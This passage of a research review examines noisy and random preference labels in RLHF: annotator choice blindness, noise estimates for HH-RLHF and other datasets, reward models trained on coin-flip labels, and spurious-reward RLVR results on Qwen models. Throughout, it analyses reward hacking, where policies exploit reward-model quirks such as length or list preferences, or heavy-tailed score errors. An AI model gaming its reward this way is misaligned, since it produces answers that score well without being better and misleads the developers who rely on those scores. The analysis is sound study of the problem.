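Wu also tested whether annotators fail to notice when someone reverses their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. Fifty participants recruited online each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. In four of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why it was better. Participants explicitly objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected.

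The result shows that annotators can't be relied on to catch a reversed label when they see only one answer and must explain it. A bug that scrambled labels after people had chosen could therefore go unnoticed, even if the software asked for explanations. But the result doesn't show that the choices themselves were random, because the swap came afterward. Ordinary annotation doesn't include such swaps, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong.

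The explanations suggest that many choices did have a basis. Wu used language models to sort them by the answer they described:

| Explanation | Trials |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 |
| Too vague to tell | 71 |

In 87 of the 129 explanations specific enough to classify, people either objected to the swap or gave reasons that matched their original choice. In the other 42, they praised features of the swapped answer, which shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make. A written reason is therefore weak evidence that a label is sound. Asking people to make the same choice again, as in the study of personal information, is a better test.

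### Estimating noise without more annotators

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated noise with Cleanlab, software that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
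| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These figures don't measure how often labels are swapped. The team counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice its number of training pairs, so the classifier apparently judged each answer without seeing its rival. That makes some correct labels look wrong. Suppose the better answer always wins and each answer's rival is drawn at random from the same pool. An answer better than 70% of the others then wins 70% of its comparisons. A classifier that sees only that answer should predict a win, and that prediction will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all answers, even the best possible classifier of this kind would contradict 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct.

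The three lowest figures come from datasets whose ratings Pan and colleagues split into high and low for their experiments. A low figure doesn't guarantee good labels, since a classifier can learn a consistent bias from the labels and then fail to flag the labels that share it.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for weak pairs in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each pair, they averaged the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's across the models, and called this preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even after training on the label.

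The team then sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest groups, a fifth of the data, did worse than chance on validation pairs, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, which is chance level. Models trained on the other six groups ranked most validation pairs correctly. These results are hard to reconcile with Wu's finding that reversing low-margin pairs does the most damage.

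The labels in the weakest fifth of pairs carry information, but they tend to favour the wrong response, and reversing them improved the models trained on those pairs. In sets of 500 validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of the weakest pairs, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero and 95.6% of the strongest.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues call the weakest fifth incorrect, but some of these labels may be correct but unusual. If the ten models had all learned to favour long answers, pairs with short winners would have low strength even when the annotators were right. GPT-4 might share that preference, so its agreement with the models can't rule this out. The middle group's labels are more likely to be close to coin flips, since neither the new models nor GPT-4 detected much preference in them.

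### Similar systems and slight preferences

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that labels become less reliable as the two answers become closer in quality, although several of the comparisons rest on small samples. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts compared reports from six systems that answer scientific questions. They agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between the two highest-ranked systems and 73.1% between the highest- and lowest-ranked. With an average of about 40 comparisons per pair of systems, this difference is less than two standard errors. The rates also count it as disagreement when one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner, so they can't be converted with the formula above.

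The short stories show the same problem. GPT-5, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models wrote them, and readers agreed on only 51.9% of their overall preferences. The average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of about 0.27, where 1 is perfect consistency, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study that used the same criteria but included many weaker models. Readers in the earlier study rated stories one at a time instead of comparing two, which may account for some of the difference.

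Some comparisons between language models are easier. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared two models' answers to 300 prompts and agreed nearly 80% of the time, even though they could choose a tie.

The strength of a person's preference is another guide to how much information the label carries. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer "much better" preferred it again in 73.9% of 46 comparisons, compared with 58.6% of 29 comparisons for "slightly better". Both answers in each pair came from the same model, which was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5. With so few comparisons, this difference is also uncertain, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use in their main tests.

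Agreement varied less by topic. On the research reports, it ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If all pairs within a topic were equally noisy, these values would correspond to swap rates of about 21% and 15%, both far below the 50% expected from coin flips.

Developers can remove close calls, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three most similar, and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. These steps raised agreement, measured on a scale that penalises large disagreements more, from 0.489 to 0.843. They then removed the 22% of pairs with no overall preference, which raised agreement to 0.878.

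Part of that increase comes from the selection itself. Among five coin flips, at least three always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement even if the labels carried no information. The effect is weaker here because annotators chose among six levels of preference instead of two, but the raw agreement figure is still the better measure of how consistently people judged. Removing close calls also means that the reward model must rank similar answers using only what it learned from clearer pairs and what its backbone provides.

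## Does optimising against such a reward model give predictable reward hacking?

Optimising against a reward model trained on random preference labels should push answers towards whatever that model happens to score highly. Once the reward model is trained, a developer can measure which features raise its scores and roughly predict how answers will first change. Predicting this before training the reward model would require the same features to raise scores from one training run to the next, and the evidence for that is weak. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy against such a model and measured how its answers changed.

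### What makes reward hacking systematic

Reward hacking is systematic when separate training runs lead policies to the same kind of bad answer. With uninformative labels, this happens only if the reward models rank answers in the same way by default. If one model favours long answers and another favours short ones, each may lead its own policy to bad answers, but no general warning about length would apply to both.

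Reward hacking also requires a policy that can produce the high-scoring answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, scores very highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model. Sampling would never produce it in practice, and training would have to change the policy drastically to reach it.

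Finally, the result is reward hacking only if the favoured feature is not a sign of quality. If random labels happened to produce a reward model that favoured accurate answers, optimising against it would improve the answers.

### How far would length move?

The effect on answer length is simplest to estimate for best-of-N sampling. Suppose that score and length are jointly normal among answers to one prompt, with correlation r. The highest of 64 scores is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer is on average about 2.34r standard deviations longer than the mean. That is 0.37 standard deviations at r = 0.16, the length correlation of Wu's clean model, and 0.91 at r = 0.39, the correlation for the model with half its labels swapped. These are only illustrations, because neither correlation is a within-prompt one.

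Reinforcement learning can go further. With a KL divergence of K, it can raise a normally distributed score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, a limit that Aouad and colleagues derive for gold reward. At that limit, length moves by r√(2K) standard deviations.

Expressing this in tokens requires the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, the average length rose from 100 to 141 tokens. The longest of eight should be about 1.42 standard deviations above average, so one standard deviation is about 29 tokens.

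| Correlation of score and length | Growth with Best-of-64 | Growth at a divergence of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 11 tokens | 29 tokens |
| 0.39 | 26 tokens | 71 tokens |
| 0.72 | 49 tokens | 131 tokens |

The last row uses the within-prompt correlation for the standard WebGPT reward model. Setting the divergence to 20 makes the formula match the growth of 130 tokens that Singhal and colleagues saw when they trained a policy against that model, so the match does not test the formula. The other rows suggest that even a weak length preference could lengthen answers noticeably under reinforcement learning, if the correlation holds for answers much longer than the starting policy usually produces.

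### What happens to quality?

If scores are unrelated to quality, selecting by score does not change average quality. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a policy that chooses without information about the rewards gains nothing on average, however far it moves. They recommend a divergence limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because moving further than the data support risks overoptimisation. Coin-flip labels carry no information about the rewards, so they do not justify any divergence.

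Weak labels give results in between. In the earlier example with 1,000 quality directions, swapping 40% of the labels cut the quality signal to a fifth but left the fitted noise unchanged. Ignoring length, the scores' correlation with quality would fall from 0.43 to 0.09, and Best-of-64 would improve quality by 0.22 standard deviations instead of 1.0. The rest of the selection would favour noise. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

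In the theory so far, a useless reward model is wasteful but harmless because the reward of each answer is treated as an independent draw, so no kind of answer is systematically bad. Real answers can be too long or too short. Suppose quality falls with the square of the distance from some ideal length, and the policy starts out near that length. Moving the average length two standard deviations away, in either direction, then lowers quality four times as much as moving it one. Optimising hard against reward models trained on coin-flip labels could therefore do predictable damage even if nobody could predict whether answers would get longer or shorter.

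Gao and colleagues describe a similar failure, extremal Goodhart, in models with informative labels. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the rule fails. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### Selecting answers with noisy reward models

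Wu tested selection by using a Gemma model to generate 64 candidate answers for each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. The reward models trained at each swap rate then selected their highest-scoring answers from between 1 and 64 candidates, and the clean reward model provided the gold score. The gold score rose by 0.335 when the clean model selected the answers, but the gain was effectively zero with the model trained at a swap rate of 50%.

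The proxy score rose with the number of candidates at every swap rate, including 50%. This rise is guaranteed, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of any 32 of them. Wu describes it as an illusion of optimisation, and a developer who watched only the proxy score could well be misled.

The zero gain is compatible with the claim that the noisy model ranked answers by length. The gold judge also scored longer answers somewhat higher, so a proxy that strongly favoured length should have gained, but only slightly. If the two models share only a preference for length, and their scores correlate with length at 0.39 and 0.16, their scores should correlate with each other at about 0.06. The noisy model should then achieve 6% of the clean model's gain, or about 0.02. If the clean model was both proxy and judge in the 0% condition, its gain of 0.335 implies that gold scores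 for the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The standard error over 200 prompts would then be about 0.01, so a gain of 0.02 would be hard to tell from zero.

The models' agreement on test pairs is harder to reconcile with this result. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, which predicts a gain of about 0.07, and the experiment should have detected a gain of that size. The agreement may depend on features that vary within HH-RLHF pairs but not among 64 answers by a single Gemma model. If so, this policy could not exploit the ordering that the models shared.

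Wu doesn't report the lengths of the selected answers, so we can't tell whether the noisy model picked longer ones. A flat gold score also doesn't prove that quality stayed the same, because the judge was another reward model that ranked only about two thirds of test pairs correctly.

### Policies trained towards length

The best evidence that a policy will follow a length preference comes from reward models trained on real labels. Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train policies against their standard reward models. To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers by length into bins of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, rising up to a target length and falling beyond it. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models compared each trained policy with its starting point.

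| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with learned reward | Wins with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, only about 2% of the reward gain came from changes other than longer answers. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two sets of answers closer together, the share from other changes was 15%. On Stack, answers were already near the length limit when training began, so the policy had to raise its reward in other ways.

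The length-only reward contained no information about quality beyond length, yet policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on the learned rewards. Length alone doesn't explain their success. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the policy lengthens its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy averaged 167 tokens and won 53%.

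This makes the effect of coin-flip labels harder to predict. If a reward model trained on them happened to favour moderately longer answers, its policy might look better to judges, and a developer could take that as proof that the labels were sound. Making answers even longer didn't seem to help. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the learned reward during training, WebGPT answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 49% of the time.

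### What happens as the signal weakens

Gao and colleagues found that the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons for reward model training also applied to optimisation. With fewer comparisons, selecting answers with the reward model hardly raised the gold score. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

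For Best-of-N, they fitted the gold gain with the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α describes the initial benefit and β the damage that builds up later. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. If weaker labels halved α and left β alone, the peak would come at half the distance and be a quarter as high. With α at zero, the gold score would fall from the start.

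The formula may not apply to a reward model that has learned nothing. Gao and colleagues excluded the two models most like one trained on random labels, both very small, because their accuracy was near chance and they didn't follow the trend.

A weak proxy can be erratic. When a prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from 10 candidates, an answer about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge". The three answers have no obvious connection, although a shared tendency could still emerge over many prompts.

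Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models of three sizes on human judgements of summaries, then used reinforcement learning to train policies against them with different KL penalties. The table gives the average score from a larger reward model trained on the same judgements.

| KL penalty | 220 million parameters, 65.8% pair accuracy | 770 million, 69.3% | 3 billion, 71.4% |
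|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.79 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

As the penalty weakened, policies trained against the least accurate model improved a little and then became much worse than under the strongest penalty. Those trained against the most accurate model were still improving at the weakest penalty. Size and accuracy changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a weaker signal, but one would expect this pattern if a weaker signal stops improving the policy after less optimisation.

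*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models allowed to diverge less from the reference model, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. This fits the view that length dominates when a model can learn little else, although the labels in those experiments were informative.

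### Does a KL penalty contain the damage?

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on their size. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty's strength by that constant. Coin-flip labels tend to produce small score differences, so an ordinary penalty might keep the policy close to its starting point.

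Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the penalty has strength β. The best policy raises the average score by s/β standard deviations, at a divergence of (s/β)²/2. With s = 0.05 and β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the score rises by 1.25 standard deviations. If length has a correlation of 0.39 with the score, it rises by about 0.5 standard deviations. If the scores were spread ten times as widely, the average score would rise by ten times as many standard deviations. A small spread therefore limits how far the policy moves, but developers remove this accidental protection when they divide rewards by their recent spread to stabilise training.

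Even a penalty of the right size can fail if the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy as the sum of true utility and an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, with no gain in utility. Suppose an error gives a reward of 1,000 to one in a million of the starting policy's answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 10, but its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08.

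If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But this guarantee holds only if the proxy includes the true utility. A reward model trained on coin flips may contain only the error, in which case light tails make high scores harder to reach under the penalty but do not improve the answers.

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also calculated that using their best adversarial sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. Both models had learned from informative data, so the tails of a noise-trained model's scores remain unknown.

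### Errors that several reward models share

The strongest test of whether a preference recurs across runs would be to train several reward models and compare them. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with informative labels. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preferences. The 25 models of each size had nearly the same pair accuracy, but they often chose different answers. Here is how often two models picked the same one of 16 answers in a dialogue task, where chance is about 6%:

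| Parameters | Same pretrained model | Different pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Reward models that started from the same pretrained weights agreed more often, so pretraining affects rankings that the labels don't determine. This resembles the inherited value differences between Llama and Gemma models. However, all these models also learned from the same informative labels, which could have brought out a shared tendency in the backbone that coin-flip labels might not.

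Differences of this kind are a reason to combine several reward models, because their separate errors partly cancel. Averaging five models with independent errors of equal variance leaves 20% of a single model's error variance. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, 60% remains, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging reward models helped most when the models had different pretraining seeds. On summaries, the best of 64 answers beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% when chosen by five that shared their pretraining and 90.0% when chosen by five pretrained separately. Even separate pretraining didn't remove every shared error. Policies trained to write preferred summaries made them twice as long, while policies trained for factual consistency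 wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Within each task, every reward model in the group rewarded the same change, but the direction of the change differed between tasks, as it would if the labels determined it.

In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, so the labels seem not to have favoured them. After reinforcement learning against three of the five reward models, or against their average, about 50% of the policies' answers contained lists. This makes lists the best candidate for a default that the reward models share and a policy exploits.

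Other explanations are possible. The 8% is approximate, and a slight difference between preferred and rejected answers might be enough to create a preference for lists, given how few added pairs created one in the UltraFeedback experiment. Lists might also occur alongside something people did prefer, such as detail. And since only three of the five models led to so many lists, the result doesn't rule out preferences that vary from run to run. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained every policy from the same starting point, which may have made it easy for the policies to learn to write lists.

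Averaging reward models worked better in a small simulated environment. According to *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), training data hardly constrain a learned reward in unfamiliar situations, where neural networks can give spuriously high scores. Averaging five reward models eliminated the resulting failures when new agents trained on the reward, apparently because the spurious scores differed enough between networks to cancel out. Coin-flip reward models with independent random heads would probably behave more like these networks, unless something other than the labels gives them a shared preference.

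### Recent evidence from policy training

Work from 2026 suggests that policies often drift towards longer answers, but it doesn't connect that drift to uninformative labels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes policies trained on grades from many different language models, without an effective KL penalty. On a benchmark of legal and financial questions, average answer length grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900 with every grader, just below the limit of 5,000. These measurements don't show whether the extra length was useful elaboration or exploited a preference for length, and the shared training setup may have encouraged long answers whatever the grader.

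Answers do not always grow longer during training, even when the judge gives longer answers higher scores. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several methods that repeatedly trained policies against a preference model produced answers of 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, while their length-adjusted win rates stalled. The paper's own method splits the preference model's score into several components and rescales them so that none can dominate. Its answers stayed at about 1,600 tokens and had the highest length-adjusted win rate of the methods compared.

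Lamparth and colleagues show why measuring a preference in advance may not predict how a policy will behave after training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the length penalty, confidence did not rise and accuracy did not fall. The results were averaged over four random seeds.

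They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature. This is because the optimised policy writes answers that differ from those in the test set, and features that were unimportant in the test set may matter more in the new answers. Predictions for a noise-trained reward model have the same problem. Its length correlation on ordinary answers may describe the first part of the drift but not a stronger preference that appears only later.

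### The missing experiment

Researchers have shown that policies exploit length preferences in reward models trained on real labels, and that a reward model trained on coin-flip labels is useless for selecting better answers. They have not shown what reinforcement learning produces when it uses a reward model trained on coin-flip labels. Wu lists full reinforcement learning as future work, and Aouad and colleagues, who simulated optimised policies by reweighting a fixed set of sampled answers, also leave policy training for later.

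Experiments with random rewards, such as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), don't fill this gap, because a fixed reward model, unlike a random reward, gives the same answer the same score each time, so the policy has a stable target.

In the closest experiment, a control by Fan and colleagues, the smaller policy improved considerably on the MATH benchmark even though its reward model had not yet been trained on any labels. An uninformative reward model therefore doesn't always make a policy worse, at least on questions with checkable answers. But we can't tell from accuracy whether the answers became longer or more heavily formatted, or whether a different random head would have made them shorter or less formatted.

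## What happens when a policy is trained on random rewards directly?

A policy can exploit a fixed reward model, but it can't exploit rewards drawn at random for every answer, because no answer earns more on average than any other. Even so, some language models have improved greatly on mathematics benchmarks after training on random rewards. Since the rewards contain no information, the gains must come from the policy or the training algorithm, and researchers still disagree about how they arise.

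### A gain of 21 points from coin flips

The experiments come from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, so no reward model is needed. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, often 16. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

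In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with a coin flip and with several other flawed rewards. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
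| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The policy also improved when each answer's chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1% instead of 50%. At 0.1%, a training step with 1,024 answers contains only about one rewarded answer. When no answer earned a reward, every advantage was zero, so the policy did not change.

When a good model is trained on random rewards, most of its rewarded answers are correct, but so are most of its unrewarded ones, as Shao and colleagues point out. Subtracting the group's average reward makes the two effects cancel, so the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards work.

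Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse. The difference seems to come from what each model had already learned. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

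If accuracy had stayed the same within each kind of answer, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by only about 10 points. Code may have helped more than that on problems where the model hadn't been using it. When Shao and colleagues made every answer start with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when the researchers rewarded them only for not repeating themselves.

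### How clipping favours likely answers

Random rewards don't favour code, so something else must have made it more common. Shao and colleagues suggest the cause is clipping, a safeguard that GRPO shares with PPO. The algorithm makes several updates on each batch of answers, and clipping limits how far they can move the policy. The algorithm stops raising a token's probability in a rewarded answer once it is more than 20% above its value when the policy wrote the answer, and stops lowering it in a penalised answer once it is more than 20% below that value.

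Within these limits, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Above the upper limit, only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit, only upward ones. Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back when it strays too far, but the limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently:

| Original probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

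A probability can't exceed 1, so the likely token's probability never reaches its upper clipping limit, and clipping can only raise it. The unlikely token's probability reaches its upper limit after rising just 0.004, and clipping then lowers it. On average, clipping should make the policy produce its already common outputs more often.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy. They turned it off in three ways, two of which also cut the number of updates to an eighth. With the third, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

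Clipping's effect also seems to depend on pretraining. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards consistently changed how varied a pretrained model's output was, but had no such clear effect on a Qwen model with random starting weights. The untrained model had no strong tendencies to reinforce, and clipping almost never happened at the standard 20% limits.

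### Problems the model had seen before

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have known many of the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue it.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completions | Llama3.1-8B, exact completions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
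| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It is very unlikely to have worked out the answers from partial questions, so its training data almost certainly included many of these problems. Its inability to complete the newer problems fits this explanation.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 percentage points on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, but that gains from flawed rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

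For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. So random rewards don't help everywhere, but this test doesn't isolate memorisation as the reason. The arithmetic problems had long decimal answers and differed from MATH-500 in many other ways, so the model's usual habits may have been less useful on them.

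Memorisation and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues argue that memorised answers already have a high probability, which clipping then increases. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that flawed rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

Some of the gain may also come from an artificially low starting score. The official chat template, a fixed format for prompts, greatly reduces the original model's accuracy. According to Wu and colleagues, much of the apparent improvement only restores the accuracy the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a better prompt.

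### Is the clipping effect too small?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training with similar settings and got a conflicting result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping, and clipping could make it worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping can't provide a useful learning signal.

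The calculation is less convincing than the experiment because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update pushes in random directions, so its total over n steps grows only with the square root of n, while the total of a constant push would grow in proportion to n. If the ordinary part is 17 times larger on average, a constant push from clipping would catch up with it after about 290 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The true ratio may be higher and the push from clipping is not constant, so this doesn't prove that clipping matters, but the small size of the push isn't enough to rule it out.

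Chen and colleagues also show that random rewards can shift a policy in a consistent way without clipping, even though the updates average zero. In a simplified case with two possible answers, the policy becomes more one-sided on average if the more likely answer has a probability below about 0.82, and less one-sided if the probability is above that.

Their explanation is that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose n of a group's G answers are correct. Compared with correct rewards, random rewards reduce the total push toward those answers by n(G − n)/G on average, before dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, the reduction is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would have given exactly that much push, so random rewards give correct answers no net push on average, however strong the model is. The formula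 can explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

The reported gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family come from QwQ-32B, which is also a Qwen model, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed. The effect therefore isn't limited to Qwen, but memorisation can't be ruled out, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 were trained on MATH-500. A smaller Qwen model that may also have been trained on the test didn't make similar gains, so memorisation isn't always enough, but it could still be necessary.

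Other attempts have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for some of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, close to its 75.85% with none reversed, but it learned nothing at 50%.

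Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies they surveyed that trained a policy used a Qwen model. A peculiarity of Qwen models could therefore affect much of the field's evidence.

### The same rewards, different policies

More recent experiments show that the starting policy matters even when the answers and rewards are identical. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more selective, task-focused mix of data. The table gives average gains over 16 runs on newly generated arithmetic problems.

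| Who wrote the stored answers | Gain of earlier version | Gain of later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. But one run accounts for almost all of the later version's 4.5-point average gain with the earlier version's answers. That run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The 13.7-point average doesn't depend on a single run in this way.

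A policy that starts at 13.5% also has much more room to rise than to fall, so large random changes would tend to raise its average. This can't be the full explanation either, because twelve later versions of the same model had average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points.

The problems were newly generated, so the model can't have memorised their answers, though it may have learned the general type of problem. In another test, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The questions were meaningless in both cases, so the policy seems to have become better at using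 skills it already had. The researchers acknowledge that the change may be superficial, for example that the policy may just produce answers more reliably.

They also prove that independent random rewards give the policy no information about which answers are correct. The proof doesn't cover using test scores to decide when to stop training or which run to keep. The best of 32 runs therefore shows a result that random training can produce but that a developer shouldn't expect.

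### Implications for reward models

A policy can develop a consistent style even when its reward doesn't favour any style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to use code in nearly every answer, although its rewards were coin flips that didn't depend on whether an answer used code. If several policies drift the same way under different reward models trained on noise, the cause may be a tendency of the shared starting policy rather than a default ordering in the reward models. This could explain the lists in the dialogue experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues.

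PPO also clips its updates, but the effect may be weaker in ordinary RLHF because developers usually add a KL penalty, which Shao and colleagues did not use. Best-of-N selection avoids the problem because it doesn't change the policy.

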